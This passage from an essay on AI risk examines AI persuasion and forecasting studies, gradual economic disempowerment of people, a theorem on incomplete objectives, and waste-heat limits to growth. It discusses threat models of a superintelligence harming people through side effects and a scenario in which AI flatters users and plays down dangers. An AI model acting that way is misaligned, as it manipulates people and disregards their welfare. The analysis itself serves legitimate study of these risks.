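The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than the argument from chaos in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence. They think machines easily beat people at chess largely because people are slow, and that speed doesn't matter in most areas of life. They expect AI to far outperform people at few real-world tasks. At many others, they think, trained people are already close to the *irreducible error*, which comes from randomness in the world and which no forecaster can remove.

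They name two such areas. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, lists the essay's forecasts on these two subjects among its weak points, arguing that events had refuted them or soon would. Both predictions were strongly tested in 2026, with different results.

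Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. That could well be true of today's systems. But in a contest with a superintelligence, AI help is useful to people only if it comes from another AI that is nearly as capable and is actually on their side.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell anyone whether their partner was human.

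The toughest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters were still 4.1 points behind after this coaching, which was not a statistically clear improvement. In Go, practising against the machine had uncovered a fatal weakness in its play.

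The AI lost its entire lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

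In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

This result undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, though it doesn't refute their prediction. They treated persuasion as an area where people are already close to the best possible performance and speed doesn't matter. The AI did much better than the best humans the researchers could find, and it did so by being fast. An opponent in a real dispute would have no reason to slow down to human speed. The prediction survives because giving up to £1 to charity is hardly acting against one's own interest. Their essay makes the same objection to an earlier test in which people could give away a £20 bonus.

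How much influence people would lose this way is less clear. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also vanished after about four and a half months. This may not matter to a persuader who needs a vote tomorrow, but one who wants to keep people convinced would have to keep talking to them. Participants were also paid to talk with strangers, and the human persuaders had to type every message from scratch. Friends, or people who had prepared text to paste in, might have done better. The experiments covered only text, so they don't show how the AI would compare with a good speaker in the same room.

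### Forecasting

The evidence on forecasting is kinder to the essay. Much of the early work tested AI on questions whose answers were already known, and *AI forecasting in 2026* distrusts those results because the answers can leak into the test. Live tournaments avoid this. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly pits a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI programs on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's scores, where zero means that the two sides did equally well:

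| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the last season was far too small to be statistically significant, but four of the ten still finished ahead of every program.

Other comparisons also come out roughly even. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer tell the best AI systems apart from *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of prediction. It described this as parity, not a win for AI. In September, AI programs took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, the Hindustan Times reported. Robert de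 Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, had already written in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), on his site Telling the Future, that such tournaments are "more like exhibition results" because they aren't strict head-to-head contests.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, rejects the claim of parity. It points out that the institute compared new AI systems with predictions that superforecasters made in 2024, working largely alone, although they do better in teams. It also says that AI systems may be copying market prices. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. These are fair criticisms of that benchmark, and the institute acknowledges the old baseline. They apply less to the Metaculus results, where a team of professionals answered the same new questions as the programs and did equally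 well.

So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has survived so far, since the programs are level with people and do not "meaningfully outperform" them. But two explanations fit the scores. Both sides may have reached the irreducible error, in which case the score should stay near zero however good the programs get. Or the programs may be overtaking people, as engines once did in chess, and the two 2026 seasons happened to fall when they were level. The change between those seasons was too small to favour either explanation. A few more years of scores should settle it, though human forecasters now use AI in their research, which will make it harder to tell whose skill the human score measures.

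De Neufville thinks the programs' main advantage is the volume of research they can do. He says one can do in half an hour what would take him a week, and he mentions a program that read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. If he is right, programs should first outperform people on questions where the facts exist but are tedious to collect. They should not gain a lead where the facts are missing or the system is too chaotic for the facts to help.

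In a contest, forecasting what would happen *if* somebody did something matters more than forecasting what will happen, because an optimiser has to compare the results of its possible moves, and of people's replies to them, before picking one. Most tournament questions test only the second skill. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the post thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions, though they expected it to improve gradually. A new benchmark for conditional questions is under way, and it will be a better guide than the present tournaments to how well AI systems could plan against people.

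## When people are no longer needed

People can lose their influence without anyone opposing them. The town's council lost its influence when the villages turned to the city's engineers and the farmers started using the city's steam mill. A superintelligence could make people obsolete in this way on a much larger scale, by making better decisions than they do and by doing their work for less than it costs to keep them alive.

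### Handing over decisions

Suppose a bank uses a machine to approve or refuse loans, and a manager can overrule it. The machine is right 95 times in 100. If the manager overrules ten of every 100 decisions without being able to tell good ones from bad ones, she will on average reverse 9.5 good decisions and correct 0.5 bad ones, so the bank will be right only 86 times in 100. To improve on the machine, she has to be right more than half the time when she overrules it. That is hard when the machine makes only five mistakes in 100, and it gets harder as the machine improves.

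Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found something similar in 2024, when they combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together helped where the people were better than the AI, and hurt where the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so they tested much weaker AI than that of 2026. If the pattern still holds, human oversight will worsen results in more and more tasks as AI improves.

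The bank therefore has a reason to tell the manager to leave the machine alone. Even then, she keeps her influence while her veto works, because she can still change any decision. She loses it if the bank later abolishes the veto. She could also get so out of practice that she no longer knows which loans to veto, in which case she could still change the outcome but not get the one she wants.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes pressures that would make such a handover hard to reverse. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to firms that don't. The machines' work may become too fast, large and complex for people to check. People also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which can begin years before the machines are ready. A student who expects machines to approve all loans in ten years has little reason to study credit,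 and the bank may later find that nobody can replace the manager.

The same could happen in AI companies that use their own models for research. Suppose such a company lets its model lead a quarter of the work while people supervise. The supervisors still have the authority to intervene, but to judge their influence we would also want to know how often they change the direction of the work and whether they could do the work themselves.

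### What people ask a chatbot to decide

People also hand over decisions in their private lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two of their co-authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers had Claude models read and rate the conversations to protect privacy. In a separate check, over 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

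Researchers looked for conversations that might lead people to believe false things, adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own, or let the AI take personal decisions for them. Severe cases of each kind occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. For decisions, "severe" meant that someone handed over many of them across different parts of life. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 per cent in conversations about software.

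Some people asked for complete romantic messages, down to the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending, and they appeared to send what Claude wrote. A few later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.018 per cent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values. They regard this as a minimum, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to tell the chatbot.

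In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the moderate and severe cases received more approval than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people were leaving ratings. The approval matters more than the trend, because a company that trains its models to earn good ratings may unintentionally train them to take over people's decisions.

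The study doesn't show that people lose the ability to take their decisions back. Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered when their beliefs are inaccurate or when their judgements and actions don't fit their values. By that standard, people can be disempowered and still keep their influence. Someone who lets Claude write their messages could still write the next one themselves, so they have lost very little influence, even if they regret what they sent. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years to find out whether they lose the ability to decide.

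### Hot dogs and buns

Someone who makes no important decisions may still do work that others need. The usual argument that people will always have such work relies on *comparative advantage*, the economist David Ricardo's 1817 principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

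| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries end up with what they wanted and save time, even though Freedonia is faster at both jobs.

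This works because each country gives up a different number of buns to make a hot dog. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it spends on one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it spends on one. Both countries gain at any price between those two figures, and here they trade at two buns per hot dog.

Now suppose Freedonia becomes a hundred times faster at both jobs. It still gives up 2.25 buns for every hot dog it makes, so it still gains by buying hot dogs from Sylvania for two buns each. The argument is therefore right that a superintelligence could be vastly better than people at everything and still gain something from their work, but the gain may be tiny. Freedonia's saving falls from an hour to 36 seconds, so it would stop trading if dealing with the Sylvanians took even a minute. It will also never pay more than 2.25 buns for a hot dog, because above that price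 it would do better to make its own.

The larger problem is that this example ignores the Sylvanians' need to eat. Yudkowsky points out that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will go on existing. Suppose a Sylvanian makes ten hot dogs a day on a rented plot of land and has to eat four of them to stay alive. They can pay at most six hot dogs a day in rent. If a Freedonian machine could make 1,000 hot dogs a day on the same plot and cost 500 hot dogs a day to run, its owner could pay up to 500 in rent. The landlord would do better to evict the Sylvanian, who would then have nowhere to make hot dogs despite still having a comparative advantage in making them.

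The result is very different if the Sylvanian owns the plot, because they can rent it to the Freedonians and live well without working. But that requires the Freedonians to pay for the land when they could take it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could have traded peacefully with the Native Americans, but for whom the land was not necessarily worth less than its inhabitants' labour. (He uses the same reasoning to deny that people could buy their sunlight from superintelligences.)

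A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Amputation of Destiny* makes a similar argument about raw materials. Suppose the materials that sustain one person could instead make a machine. The machine can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and the person can make one widget or one gadget. Together they can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, while two machines can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. We can use comparative advantage to work out how best to divide work between a machine and a person who both already exist, but it doesn't show that sustaining the person is the best use of the materials.

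### Horses and hay

Horses were no longer needed for most work once engines could do it. The economic historian Gregory Clark reports in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Clark notes that every horse could have stayed in work at some wage, but that this wage would not have paid for its feed. Owners therefore stopped breeding horses, even though comparative advantage still applied to them.

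People differ from horses in two ways that could matter a great deal. First, horses did a narrow range of jobs and couldn't retrain, whereas people whose families had farmed for centuries moved into factories and then offices. They could do this because there was always other work they did more cheaply than machines, and it would stop working if machines became cheaper at all of it. Second, people own land and other property, which horses never did, and they could charge for its use even if their work was no longer needed.

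### A wage with a ceiling

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out in *We Won't be Missed* what might happen to wages if machines could do everything. He assumes that people develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defines as the know-how to do all economically valuable work with computers and distinguishes from superintelligence. He also assumes that *compute*, the total amount of computation available, keeps growing without limit.

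In the model, people and computers can do the same work, and the amounts add up:

work done = human labour + compute ÷ α

Here α is the compute needed to do as much of a particular job as one person does. If α is very large, a computer can do the job, but using one may not be worth the expense.

Restrepo then divides work into two types. *Bottleneck* work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and he suggests that producing food, energy and science may be bottleneck work. *Supplementary* work doesn't have to expand, and he suggests the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples. He proves that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

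This is consistent with comparative advantage, because people can have a comparative advantage in some essential work without being the only ones who do it. If only people did that work, their fixed number would hold back the whole economy as everything else grew, so computers would have to do some of it too. In the hot-dog example, Freedonia likewise makes some of its own hot dogs while buying others from Sylvania.

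If all work is a bottleneck, total output in the long run is:

output = A × (compute + the compute that would replace all workers)

A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. A worker's wage is A multiplied by the compute needed to replace them in the most demanding job they can do. No employer will pay more, because compute could do the same work for that amount. People in supplementary jobs that computers haven't taken over earn less than their replacement would cost, since otherwise somebody would replace them.

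Suppose there are 100 workers, it takes 10 units of compute to replace each one, and A is 1. Each worker earns 10. If there are 1,000 units of compute, output is 2,000 and the workers receive half of it. If compute grows to 99,000 units, output is 100,000 and the workers receive 1 per cent, though each still earns 10. As compute keeps growing, labour's share of income approaches zero even if no one's wage falls.

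The workers' bargaining power falls along with their share. If half of them go on strike when there are 1,000 units of compute, output drops by a quarter. With 99,000 units, it drops by 0.5 per cent. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

By his own figures, this world is some way off. He puts the capacity of existing computers at 10^21 operations a second, using a 2023 estimate, and that of a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18. To match eight billion human brains, computing capacity would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold. But this comparison assumes that replacing a person takes as much computing power as their brain has, and AI might need far less.

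More capable AI doesn't necessarily lower wages in this model. If AI gets better at every task by the same factor, it takes less compute to replace a worker, but each unit of compute also produces more, and the two effects cancel out. A worker's wage falls if AI improves mainly at that worker's tasks.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they weren't, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. This holds only for the total, so workers with a particular skill could lose. The argument also fails if land or energy is scarce, because the people in the zone would then have to outbid the machines for it, like the Sylvanian tenant. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and rents together would rise, and people own the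 land as well as their labour.

Restrepo and Yudkowsky agree about the economics here but make different assumptions about property. Restrepo assumes a competitive market in which people keep what they own and the machines' owners must pay for what they use, while Yudkowsky assumes that a superintelligence that doesn't care about people will take whatever it can use. Yudkowsky's assumption may be right, but it depends on who would win a contest and what the superintelligence wants, neither of which can be determined from the theory of trade.

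Fortune (2026) reported that, according to this paper, AGI won't automate most human jobs because they aren't important enough. The paper presents this only as a possibility, which depends on how much of today's work turns out to be supplementary. Jobs that survived for this reason would also give people little influence. A cellist who keeps her job because nobody thinks replacing her is worth the compute has an income and perhaps an enjoyable life, but if she went on strike, she would disrupt nothing beyond the concert.

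### Young workers

Evidence from the labour market is mixed so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found a marked relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. AI may therefore be making it harder for young people to enter some occupations without displacing their older colleagues.

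We can use figures like these to learn whether employers are hiring fewer beginners, and later whether the beginners found other work. Present AI systems still leave plenty of jobs for people, so we can't learn from the figures what would happen if there were no other work. Earlier waves of automation also displaced some workers, so a fall in the hiring of beginners doesn't show that this wave will end differently.

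Good news about jobs and pay is equally hard to interpret, because wages could rise whether or not people will remain necessary. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. In Restrepo's model, people whose tasks AI can't yet do can earn a large premium until AI catches up.

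Labour's share of national income would be more informative than wages or employment. Kulveit and colleagues report that it has stayed at around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. The share should stay roughly there if AI is another technology of that kind, but if AI is making people unnecessary, it should eventually fall and keep falling, even if wages and employment look healthy for years.

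### Gradual disempowerment

Losing wages would reduce people's influence more if governments and other institutions also stopped serving them, which Kulveit and colleagues argue could happen. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but institutions also serve people because they need people to function. The researchers consider this dependence the more important influence, and say it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

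States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Rulers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, and even dictators have needed enough people to cooperate. A state that raised its money by taxing AI companies, and used those companies' systems as clerks and soldiers, would have much less reason to care what its citizens think.

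Culture has depended on people too. A creed that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which has limited how destructive a successful creed can be. If AI systems produce and spread most ideas, a creed could flourish without any healthy human followers. Each of these changes could also speed up the others, since companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and opinions in their favour. All of this could happen without an AI that seeks power, if AI becomes the cheaper or better option in one role after another.

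Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are now, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs and may not survive.

A commenter on a related paper, *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, thinks the word "disempowerment" blurs this difference. The commenter would accept a world in which people receive less than 1 per cent of all income but live well, and considers it more or less the default outcome. Kulveit and colleagues draw the distinction but regard even the comfortable version as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards the ends they choose. The two sides disagree about how much influence is worth to people who already have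 what they need, and better economic forecasts wouldn't resolve that.

### Would everybody lose, or only most people?

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose their economic power. He accepts that human wages will disappear but points out that people will own the machines, so the income will go to the owners. If AI systems earned wages, competition might drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because building more computers is quick. Governments could tax whatever remained. He also finds it hard to see how a few dozen heads of government and company bosses would all let themselves lose power if truthful AI advisers were warning them.

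A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment*, a forum post about the paper, has similar doubts. They ask how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician could win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the economy built gold statues to AI gods.

These are good objections to the claim that everybody would lose influence, but most people still could. Davidson expects the process to concentrate power in a few owners, executives and officials. Someone with no shares and no useful work would have about as little influence under those people as under AI systems. He also sketches a scenario in which nearly everyone loses influence. People come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the dangers, and they start to think it is fine for AI to pursue its own goals. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but he still considers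 it much less likely than a small group seizing power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

Davidson also objects that handing decisions to AI could be good. People are often selfish and incompetent, he writes, and future AI might see human decision-making much as adults see a ten-year-old making big decisions. People would keep their influence if the AI pursued their new wishes whenever they changed their minds. If it instead did what it considered best for them regardless, they might be well looked after, but they would have lost their influence.

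Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that arguments like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows a historian's image of technology opening a door that people must still decide to walk through. He also expects people to react to what they believe AI will do, so the greatest upheaval might come before the technology does, much as a rumour can make depositors empty a sound bank.

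*Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people wouldn't notice and organise, and answers that pressure in one area undermines resistance in the others. But it says much more about what would weaken resistance than about what might provoke it, so the criticism seems fair. Many people in history have fought hard when they were about to lose their livelihoods.

Much then depends on when people resist. Davidson suggests leaving the problem until it starts to appear, because people will understand it better and will have powerful AI to help them. The strike in Restrepo's model suggests acting earlier. When workers still produce half of all output, a strike by half of them cuts output by a quarter, but the danger seems remote and most people have little reason to strike. By the time workers produce only 1 per cent, the danger is obvious but the strike achieves almost nothing. People who wait for clear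 evidence may get it only after they have lost most of their bargaining power, unless they have another source of influence.

### Ownership, votes and law

Some people already have influence that doesn't depend on their being useful. A retired shareholder can vote to replace a company's directors, and a citizen who has never had a job can help to remove a government. But these rights work because other people uphold them. Clerks count votes, judges enforce contracts, and police officers remove a president who refuses to leave. If machines took over these jobs, the rights would work only if the machines upheld them.

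As with the ten switches, people keep their influence if the machine follows their instructions. If the machines that run companies, courts and armies followed the instructions of owners and voters just as reliably, people could have as much influence as they do now without doing any work. They might even have more, since Davidson suggests everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests.

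Some ways of sharing the wealth would protect people's influence better than others. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. A guaranteed income might let people buy everything they want. But if they can't affect how large it is or what else the economy does, they are like the person whose account an AI tops up to a million dollars. If they also vote on how the public compute is used, they keep some influence over the economy.

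The law could also reserve some decisions for people, for example by requiring a human judge to sign every prison sentence. This would protect the judge's legal authority but not her ability to judge cases. If she no longer understood the cases and signed whatever the machine gave her, she would be in the same position as the bank manager who had forgotten how to judge a loan.

People who relied only on such rights would also find it harder to recover from a single defeat. As long as somebody needs their work, workers who lose their savings can earn more, and workers who lose the vote can strike to get it back. People whose work nobody needs could do neither. If a government cancelled their shares or their votes, they would need its machines to disobey it, or some other powerful party to take their side.

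## When the system ignores people and its side effects reach them

Suppose a company dams a river to power aluminium production. It has nothing against the town that depends on the river, but the dam dries out the riverbed. The river carries 100 units of water a day, and each unit that passes through the turbines powers the making of one tonne of aluminium. The town needs two units. If the engineers rank their plans by aluminium alone, they take the whole river, because that yields 100 tonnes and leaving the town its water yields 98. The town's small need doesn't protect it, because the engineers give the townspeople no weight. With even slight weight on the townspeople, the engineers might leave them the two units.

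A superintelligence that ignored people would stand in the same relation to everything they depend on, including water, farmland and a tolerable temperature.

### The variables that an objective leaves out

Stuart Russell (2014), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine*, a short piece for the website Edge. A system may control many variables but have an objective that depends on only some of them. Russell warns that it will often set the other variables to extreme values, and that people may hate the result if they care about one of them. King Midas had the same problem when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and did not exclude food.

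*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts Russell's claim that this often happens for a system that maximises something, but finds it less obvious for one that only needs to reach an ordinary value. A company with an order for exactly 50 tonnes of aluminium needs only half the river. But if it wants to be as sure as possible of filling the order, it may store the other half in case of drought, leaving the town without water even though the company's target is modest.

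Another post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, argues that a system will choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. This argument has some merit, because engineers who aren't sure that their dam can hold a full reservoir have a good reason to let some water out. But they do it to protect the dam. The town benefits only because the water happens to flow past it, and that benefit ends once the engineers confirm that the dam will hold.

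### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned Russell's point into a theorem. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person can't list them all, so they give a robot an objective that includes only some. The robot then keeps changing the world, within feasible limits, to raise its score on that objective.

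The result depends on the assumption that all the attributes draw on a shared resource, so having more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum. The first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its objective will be at its minimum in that state. To prove this, suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resource on an attribute in its objective. That would raise its score, so it hadn't yet reached its final state.

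Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they mention only the first two. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four values to add up to no more than 100. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no value can fall below zero:

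| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Robot's score | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the robot helps the designers. The midway state is the best possible one for them, but the robot continues past it because its score is still rising. Someone who saw only the first half of the run would conclude that the objective was good.

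In this example the designers end up only slightly worse off than they began, because nothing can fall below zero. The second theorem covers worse cases. If at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually bring the person below any given level of value, however terrible, whichever attributes they mentioned and whatever method the robot uses. The result holds exactly when, for every level of value, the feasible worlds at or above that level form a *compact* set. Roughly, pushing any attribute too far in either direction must lead to a world that is impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns usually have this effect, since a person dying of thirst gets little from another tonne of aluminium.

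### When the theorem fails

The result can fail in several ways, and most of them suggest something people could do.

It fails if the person doesn't mind the trade. Someone who cares only about the total in two bank accounts loses nothing when a robot maximises the first by emptying the second into it. It also fails if the attributes don't compete. If the smelter drew its power from a different river, the engineers would gain nothing by drying out the town's river. And if the smelter needed the townspeople as workers, keeping them supplied with water would raise aluminium output. That protection would last only as long as the company needed the workers, so becoming obsolete, though harmless in itself, can expose people to side effects that their usefulness had prevented.

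A third solution is to make the robot keep every attribute that the objective omits unchanged. Any gain in the robot's score is then a gain for the person, provided that the objective values the attributes it includes as the person does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is difficult, because the robot has to preserve many attributes that nobody has specified.

People could also update the objective over time, or switch the robot off. In the table, a designer who checked the system midway could stop it there. The paper proves that regular updates lead to steady improvement under certain conditions, mainly that the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If it might waste resources without limit, the safest policy is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. If the robot also keeps the attributes that the objective doesn't mention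 unchanged, repeated updates bring the person to the best feasible world. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among works on limiting how hard a system optimises, and a robot that stopped optimising at a score of 10 would have done no harm.

These remedies require the robot to preserve what people value or accept their corrections. A superintelligence that ignored people would do neither. However, the person in the model can change the world only through the robot. This leaves out an advantage of real townspeople, who could dig a well themselves.

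### How much heat Earth can take

The theorem doesn't specify which attributes would suffer or how soon, but writers on AI risk have proposed several ways an indifferent AI could harm people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?* that it might burn living things for energy, or use so much of the Sun's light that Earth freezes. Paul Christiano, another AI risk researcher, replied that he found it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mentions boiling oceans as one possible by-product.

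One such by-product is simple enough to calculate. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth has to warm up until it radiates as much as it takes in. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out the consequences for a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing. Their formula amounts to this:

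new temperature = present temperature × (1 + added heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4)

Sunlight reaches Earth at 1,360 watts per square metre. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, that is a quarter as much, or 340 watts per square metre, and Earth reflects about 30 per cent of it. The remaining 238 watts per square metre, over a surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, come to 1.2 × 10^17 watts. That is about 5,900 times the average rate of human energy use in 2022, which was 2 × 10^13 watts, or about 180,000 terawatt-hours over the year. Earth's average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, or 15 °C.

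| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings needed | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59 | 6 | 0.7 °C |
| 9% | 510 | 9 | 6 °C |
| 18% | 1,050 | 10 | 12 °C |
| 72% | 4,300 | 12 | 42 °C |
| 100% | 5,900 | 12 to 13 | 54 °C |

Balbi and Lingam take the three middle levels of warming from earlier research. A rapid rise of about 6 °C might make the world's ecosystems collapse. With 12 °C of warming, large parts of the planet could become uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. With around 42 °C of warming, Earth could start to lose its oceans, as water vapour rises high into the atmosphere and escapes. In the last row, the average surface temperature is about 70 °C.

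The first six doublings bring less than a degree of warming, and the next six bring more than forty. Anyone judging the danger by the warming so far would see little reason to worry until about three-quarters of the doublings had happened.

### Which energy counts

All the energy from fossil fuels and nuclear power counts as added heat, because it would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. So does sunlight collected in space and beamed to Earth. Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power may add no heat directly, because their energy would have become heat anyway. The figure for present energy use therefore slightly overstates the heat added, but correcting it would hardly change the number of doublings.

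Solar panels on the ground fall in between, because they add heat only by absorbing light that Earth would have reflected. This added heat is at most 30 per cent of the power they collect. If perfectly black panels covered the entire planet, the formula gives an average temperature of about 42 °C. Crops would fail whatever the temperature, because no sunlight would reach them. An optimiser that relied on sunlight would therefore cause less warming but take more land.

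The calculation is crude in other ways, most of which make its estimate of warming too low. It ignores feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam tested the formula on heavily industrialised regions, it gave a warming of 0.36 °C, where a detailed climate simulation had given 0.44 to 0.54 °C. If machines somehow turned only a tenth of their energy into heat, they would reach each row of the table three or four doublings later. The oceans would also delay the warming, but only briefly by human standards, because heat equal to all absorbed sunlight could warm all seawater by 1 °C in about a year and a half.

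### How soon

Waste heat is a negligible problem today. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned that the heat people produce would rival the Sun's in less than two hundred years if energy use kept growing at the same rate. Energy use has grown more slowly since. At 2 per cent a year, the typical rate since 1800, it would reach the last row of the table in about 440 years. Total energy demand grew by only about 1.3 per cent in 2025, based on figures in Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026), and at that rate it would take about 670 years.

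Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or less than 0.3 per cent of human energy use. It would have to double 21 times to equal the sunlight that Earth absorbs. The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly one doubling in five years. At that pace, 21 doublings would take a little over a century. Nobody is predicting this, and the agency says shortages of chips, grid connections and turbines are already holding growth back.

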